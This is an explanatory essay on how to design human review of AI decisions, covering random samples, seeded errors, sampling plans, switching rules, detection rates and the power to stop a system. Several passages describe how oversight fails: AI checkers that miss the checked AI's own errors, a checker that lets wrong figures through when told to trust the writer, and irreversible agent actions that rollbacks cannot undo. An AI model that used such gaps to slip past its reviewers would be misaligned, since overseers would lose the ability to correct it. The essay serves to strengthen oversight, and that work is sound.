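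| Utah's AI prescription renewals | Doctors check the first 250 patients in advance, the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% | How often doctors must agree with the AI | Doctors agreed with 91% of renewals, but nobody knows how many errors they missed |

A better review quota for AI decisions would also specify how reviewers choose cases, what share of errors they must notice, and when someone has to stop the system.

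### Splitting 2,000 reviews

Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. The organisation can review 2,000 decisions a month, and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they review. If they choose those decisions at random, they will review about 20 of the 1,000 errors and catch about 12.

The organisation could split the same 2,000 reviews three ways. It might know of 5,000 decisions that are more likely to be wrong, for example because documents are missing, and this risk group might contain 400 of the errors. Reviewers would then check 1,400 cases from the risk group, 500 random cases and 100 seeded errors, which are known mistakes that the organisation places among the real cases to measure the detection rate.

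| Type of review | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 500 | 5 | 3 |
| Risk group | 1,400 | 112 | 67 |
| Seeded errors | 100 | 100 (planted) | 60 (planted) |

Reviewers now catch about 70 errors instead of 12, because 8% of the decisions in the risk group are wrong. They also introduce fewer new errors for each one they fix. If they mistakenly override 1% of correct decisions, they create 20 new errors while fixing 12 under the flat quota, compared with 18 while fixing 70 under the split.

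Reviewing the random cases and the seeds catches very few real errors, but it lets the organisation estimate its error rate. Reviewers find three errors in the 500 random cases, or 0.6%. They also find 60 of the 100 seeds, so the organisation divides 0.6% by 0.6 and gets the true rate of 1%. One month's estimate is rough, since three errors are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A year of such samples would narrow the range to about 0.7% to 1.4%. But if reviewers spent all 2,000 reviews on the risk group, they would catch 96 errors a month, 26 more than with the split.

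Under either plan, reviewers still miss more than 900 errors a month. The larger gain comes from repairing the causes. If one fault produces 300 of the 1,000 errors, fixing it prevents more than four times as many errors as reviewers catch under the split. The split also makes such a fault easier to spot. If the fault produces the same share of errors in the risk group, it will account for about 21 of the 70 errors caught, compared with three or four of the 12 caught under the flat quota.

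The Swedish MASAI trial showed that targeting also works in practice for second readings of mammograms. A case can also merit review for reasons other than the likelihood of an error. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention where uncertainty is high and before consequential changes that are difficult to reverse.

However, a risk score may miss new kinds of error. Suppose a software update introduces a fault that affects 200 decisions a month, none of which look risky. Reviewers checking the 500 random cases would have about a 45% chance of finding it in the first month and an 84% chance within three months. That is slow, but reviewers who checked only the risk group would never find it.

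Another common way to pick risky cases is to run an AI several times and review the cases where its answers differ. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort about 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight different setups. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same answer, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Reviewers who saw only the questions where the setups disagreed would have missed all 191.

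### A test case in food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, already uses random samples to measure errors and targeted review to catch them. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, re-examine their files and interview them again. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, the amount overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves, but states can decide how many extra cases to check before issuing benefits.

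Many states use statistical models to choose those cases. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated whether AI could make the checks cheaper. He compared three approaches:

- In risk-based review, a model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay slip.
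- In combined review, staff first check the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Of the 27 states and districts that started at 6% or above, combined review brought 26 below the threshold, risk-based review brought 25, and AI-based review brought 19. In the typical state where both methods worked, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review.

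These results depend on assumptions about an AI system that nobody has yet tested on real case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and 80% of its flags would be real errors. Staff would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged. At those rates, they would correct nearly eight errors an hour. Without flags, staff would take ten minutes to search one part of a file and would correct half of the errors there. If one in five of the parts they searched contained an error, they would correct 0.6 errors an hour.

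Chohlas-Wood varied most of these assumptions, and combined review stayed cheaper in most states. He did not vary the share of flags that are real, though staff could waste much of their time on false ones. Even if only one flag in five were real, staff would correct about 1.9 errors an hour, three times as many as without flags.

The simulation also gives a reason to keep some ordinary review. An AI that reads the file can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In the simulation for Massachusetts, AI-based review found every error it could detect, and the state's error rate was still above 6%.

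### Choosing the sample size

To decide how many random cases to review, an organisation first needs to know what error rate it can tolerate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives one from the cost of checking. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it and c the time it costs later if nobody finds it. Checking every piece of work is worthwhile only if the error rate is above

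break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. By the rule of three, an organisation needs about 3 ÷ 0.0085 clean cases to show that its system is below this rate. Lijo's exact figure is 352, assuming reviewers would notice any error in those cases. If reviewers notice only 60% of errors, the organisation would need nearly 600.

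The result depends heavily on whose time is counted. If a missed error takes up 60 minutes of the company's time and 540 of the customer's, a company that ignores the customer's time gets a break-even rate of 10% and could justify stopping its checks after about 30 clean cases. This is a good reason for a regulator, rather than the company, to set the tolerable rate.

Allowing no errors in a sample can lead reviewers to reject good systems. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that sampling plans in quality control therefore set both the number of cases to check and the number of errors allowed. According to NIST, the US standards institute, such a plan is meant to pass good quality with high probability and poor quality only rarely.

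Suppose a regulator considers a 0.2% error rate good and 1% unacceptable. A sample of 230 cases with no errors allowed would fail a system at the 1% rate 90% of the time, but also fail a good one 37% of the time. Checking 668 cases and allowing up to three errors would fail the bad system just as often and the good one only about 5% of the time. If reviewers notice 60% of errors, the larger sample would have to grow to about 1,100 cases, which would take more than two months of the random reviews in the example.

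### Tighter checks after failures

Factories and their customers have long had rules for changing how strictly they inspect. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects some items from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. The US military developed standard procedures for this during the Second World War. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* sets out how the level of inspection changes under one of the later military standards:

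| Change in inspection | What triggers it |
| --- | --- |
| Normal to tightened | The buyer rejects two of five consecutive batches |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Tightened to stopped | Inspection stays tightened for five batches in a row |

Another military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, lets the buyer return from tightened to normal inspection only if the supplier has also corrected the cause of the failures, so passing five batches by luck is not enough.

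These switching rules can apply to paperwork as well as machine parts. ISO (2005), the international standards body, lists records and administrative procedures among the uses of one of its sampling schemes. It says that tightening inspection protects the customer if quality falls, while the prospect of cheaper inspection encourages the supplier to keep quality high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements for AI agents that demonstrate reliability. The switching rules also bring back stricter review if performance gets worse. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, by contrast, relaxes review after a set number of patients.

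AI decisions would need faster switching rules, because they have often taken effect before anyone reviews the sample, whereas a factory's customer can send back a rejected batch. If each week's decisions counted as a batch, the rules would take at least seven weeks to stop a faulty system, because inspection would first have to tighten and then stay tightened for five batches. The system in the example would make about 160,000 decisions in that time.

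AI systems also change more abruptly than most production lines. *MIL-STD-105E* assumes that a series of batches comes from "a stable environment". A new version of a model can behave differently from the old one, so an update should cancel any reduction in review that was based on the old version's record.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Many use a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The screener learns immediately whether they caught the false threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass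 a test before they return to work.

Results were much worse in undercover tests in the United States. ABC News reported that in 2015 screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which investigators tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screeners failed more than half of a later set of tests, with one source putting the failure rate at around 80%.

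One possible explanation is that the false images are too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. But even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they would still have had to catch about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. It probably matters more that undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint. In one, screeners failed to find a fake explosive taped to an investigator's back even after he had set off an alarm. Seeded errors test only the step they are added to, so an organisation also needs occasional tests of the whole process.

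Seeds for AI decisions can also be too easy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The AI models found the first set so easily that the researchers had to create subtler errors, sometimes by deleting important information. Easy seeds make an organisation's error rate look too low. If reviewers found 90 of the 100 seeds in the example but only 60% of real errors, the organisation would calculate an error rate of 0.67% instead of 1%. Past mistakes found through appeals would make more realistic seeds than invented ones, but they leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

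Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real ones, but only of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, because people began to look for the planted targets' features. If an organisation always plants wrong incomes, its reviewers may learn to look mainly at incomes.

Seeds also don't replace a second reader, and the main reason to use them is to measure detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared pairs of people who searched the same images with individuals who searched half as many real images plus a large number of seeded ones. In the more realistic of two small experiments, the seeds led people to find more targets and raise more false alarms, and they told targets from harmless shapes about as well as two readers did.

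### Can reviewers spot the seeds?

Reviewers who recognise a seeded test case will probably take more care over it than over a real one. The crime laboratory that serves Houston's police has shown that this problem is manageable. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team created false cases with invented names and addresses. The team packed the evidence in police envelopes and submitted requests in the names of officers who had agreed to this. Between 2015 and 2018, the team submitted 973 false cases, and analysts identified 51 of them (5%) as tests. Analysts may have suspected others without saying so, but the reported rate is low enough for the results to be useful.

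Hiding the tests matters because, according to *Blind testing in firearms*, a test may overstate forensic analysts' accuracy if they know they are taking it. In a 1977 comparison that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary cases than on samples they knew were tests.

Seeding AI decisions should be easier in one respect, because a false digital file needs no envelope or fingerprint. But the organisation must make sure that a seeded decision never affects a real person. The Houston team, for example, kept its volunteers' fingerprints out of state and national searches.

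### A required detection rate

The EU's airport rules set a minimum detection rate on seeded images, and a regulator could do the same for people who review AI decisions. Other signs of diligence can mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the output but still lacked the evidence they needed to spot hidden defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise recommends measuring detection and the quality of the response instead of checking that an approval button exists.

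A minimum detection rate also needs a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

Noticing an error doesn't always lead to a better decision. The EduPanel experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases when the AI was wrong, close to the 17% when it was right. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a hospital deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in patients' final records. A regulator should therefore count a seed as caught only if the reviewer would have stopped or corrected the decision.

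How a reviewer corrects an AI agent also matters. Chen, Jiang and colleagues had AI systems make decisions about patients step by step. When a system made an error, telling it what was wrong and why resolved the error 73.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it was only told to reconsider. But 30.2% of the detailed corrections led to a new, potentially unsafe decision within the next two steps, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider, so a corrected agent needs another check.

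Testing individual reviewers takes many seeded errors. Suppose each reviewer gets 20 a month and must catch at least 60% of them. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average would fail in 11% of months by chance, and one who catches 50% would pass in 25%. With 100 seeded errors, these chances fall to about 1% and 3%. A rule could therefore judge the team every month and individuals twice a year.

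Regular seeds also help interpret other signs of trouble. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an AI less often over time. A decline could mean that the reviewers are tired or that the AI has improved, and seeds can show which. The paper also recommends moving reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the job without AI to keep their skills.

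### Surges and the power to stop

If an AI system refers doubtful cases to people, a small technical change can overwhelm them. Yorke tested a rule that sent an answer to a person whenever the AI's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers across setups that were about equally accurate. In the example of 100,000 decisions a month, that range would mean 900 to 41,000 reviews.

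A quota should specify what happens when the queue grows too long. The organisation could keep trained staff on call or slow the AI down. It should not let reviewers catch up by spending less time on each case, or leave people waiting as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Surges may get worse as AI agents deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to plan for.

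Someone must also have the power to stop the system if reviewers find too many errors. MIL-STD-1916 lets the government refuse further deliveries until the supplier has removed the causes of the defects, and inspection then restarts at the tightened level. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that people should keep the last-resort power to halt AI systems, because every automated check inside the system might be compromised.

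*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. A person therefore has to check those actions before the agent takes them.

An organisation also needs another way to do the work if it stops its AI. If staff took 20 minutes to make each decision by hand, 100,000 decisions a month would require about 280 people working 120 hours each. An agency that has let those people go may be formally able to stop its AI, but claimants would then wait for their money. A plan for a partial stop would be more realistic, with staff deciding the riskiest cases and the AI handling the rest at a slower pace.

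### AI as the first checker

People can review only 2% of the decisions in the example, but a second AI could check all of them and pass the doubtful ones to people. Suppose it flags 70% of the errors and 2% of the correct decisions. It would flag about 2,680 decisions, and 26% of them would be errors. If people used their 1,400 targeted reviews on the flagged decisions, they would catch about 220 errors instead of 67.

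AI checkers often perform much worse than this on the errors that matter. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine. When researchers removed a fact from a clinical note, AI checkers were little better than chance at telling the shortened note from the original, though they were good at noticing altered or added facts. In a test of advice about children's health, AI checkers passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. Results can also depend on how the checker's instructions are worded. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only those instructions raised the share of suspected errors the checker confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

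An AI checker may also share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing two rates:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the AI's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently seeded errors that it misses

A ratio of 1 means the checker finds the AI's own errors as well as it finds anyone else's. Suppose it misses 30% of seeded errors but 80% of the AI's own, a ratio of about 2.7. It would flag only 200 of the 1,000 real errors, and people would catch about 77, barely more than with the simple risk group. Seeds written by people would not reveal this problem, because the checker would still find 70% of them.

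AI checkers can also check too little if they trust the AI whose work they are checking. Lijo had an AI check briefs written by another AI against companies' financial filings. When he told the checker that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it did, the checker examined seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he told it the true error rate.

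Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the cases an AI checker did not flag, without seeing its result. The 500 random reviews in the example would serve this purpose. An AI checker makes the random sample more important, because people would otherwise see only the errors the checker can detect.

### Disputed errors and flattering numbers

Detection rates depend on people agreeing about what counts as an error. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations but often disagreed about which of an AI's warnings were meaningful. They recommend that reviewers settle disagreements over questions with a right answer, such as whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care. For questions that may not have one, such as whether a note is complete enough, they recommend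 that the organisation record how far experts differ. Seeded errors therefore work best for questions with a right answer.

Companies could also use disagreement to make their AI look more accurate, by excluding "ambiguous" decisions from the random sample. Yorke found that leaving out questions on which the AI's setups disagreed raised its measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers.

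If developers keep whichever version of a system an AI checker scores highest, they also favour versions whose mistakes the checker misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, according to an AI checker, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend testing each new version on cases that developers have never used, with assessors who don't know which version they are judging.

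Even an accurate measure can encourage bad decisions. SNAP's payment error rate is based on households that receive benefits, so wrongly refusing someone doesn't raise it. Some states have considered restricting eligibility to avoid the new charges. For AI decisions, the random sample should include refusals as well as approvals.

The best protection is for someone outside the reviewing team to draw the random sample, write the seeds and report the results. The Houston quality team, for example, was separate from the laboratory sections it tested. Someone also has to use the results. In 2016, GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that not all airports had sent their threat-image scores to the national database, which limited the scores' use for training. A later review, GAO's *Aviation Security*, found that the screening agency had improved its undercover tests but still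 needed to address vulnerabilities.

### Proof before use

All these designs assume that an organisation may use the AI while it finds out whether oversight works. Green wants evidence and public approval first, and would also make an agency explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight.

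Green's proposal addresses whether the government should automate a decision. A review quota can't settle that, because it measures how often an AI misapplies a policy. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the agency. With a quota alone, while the agency collects data, its errors harm people.

A trial before launch may not predict how reviewers behave later. Radiologists, for example, missed more cancers at work than in the laboratory. An agency's reviewers may also become less careful after months with a system that is usually right. The agency should therefore require evidence from a trial before launch, then use seeded errors and random samples to test whether that evidence still holds. For the trial, it could run the AI on old cases, with seeded errors and a realistic workload, before letting the AI affect anyone.

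### A simple minimum

Many organisations will not have a statistician to design such a system. The consultant John D. Cook defends standard sampling plans, arguing that the benefits of everyone using the same rules outweigh the efficiency of a custom plan. An inspector can also enforce a fixed number more easily than a risk model. However, MIL-STD-105E advises against requiring particular sampling plans in military specifications, and one number would not suit every kind of decision.

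A reasonable compromise is to set a few minimums and let organisations do more. A regulator might require 500 random reviews and 100 seeded errors a month, a minimum time per case and a minimum detection rate. At five minutes per case, the 600 reviews would take 50 hours a month, which is manageable for an organisation that makes 100,000 decisions a month. An office that makes 200 decisions a month could review them all and share a set of seeded errors with similar offices.

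Organisations might treat the minimum as all they need to do, much as US laboratories seem to have treated the cap on Pap smears as the normal limit. Switching rules would reduce this risk, because an organisation whose reviewers found too many errors would have to review more than the minimum until it had fixed the cause.
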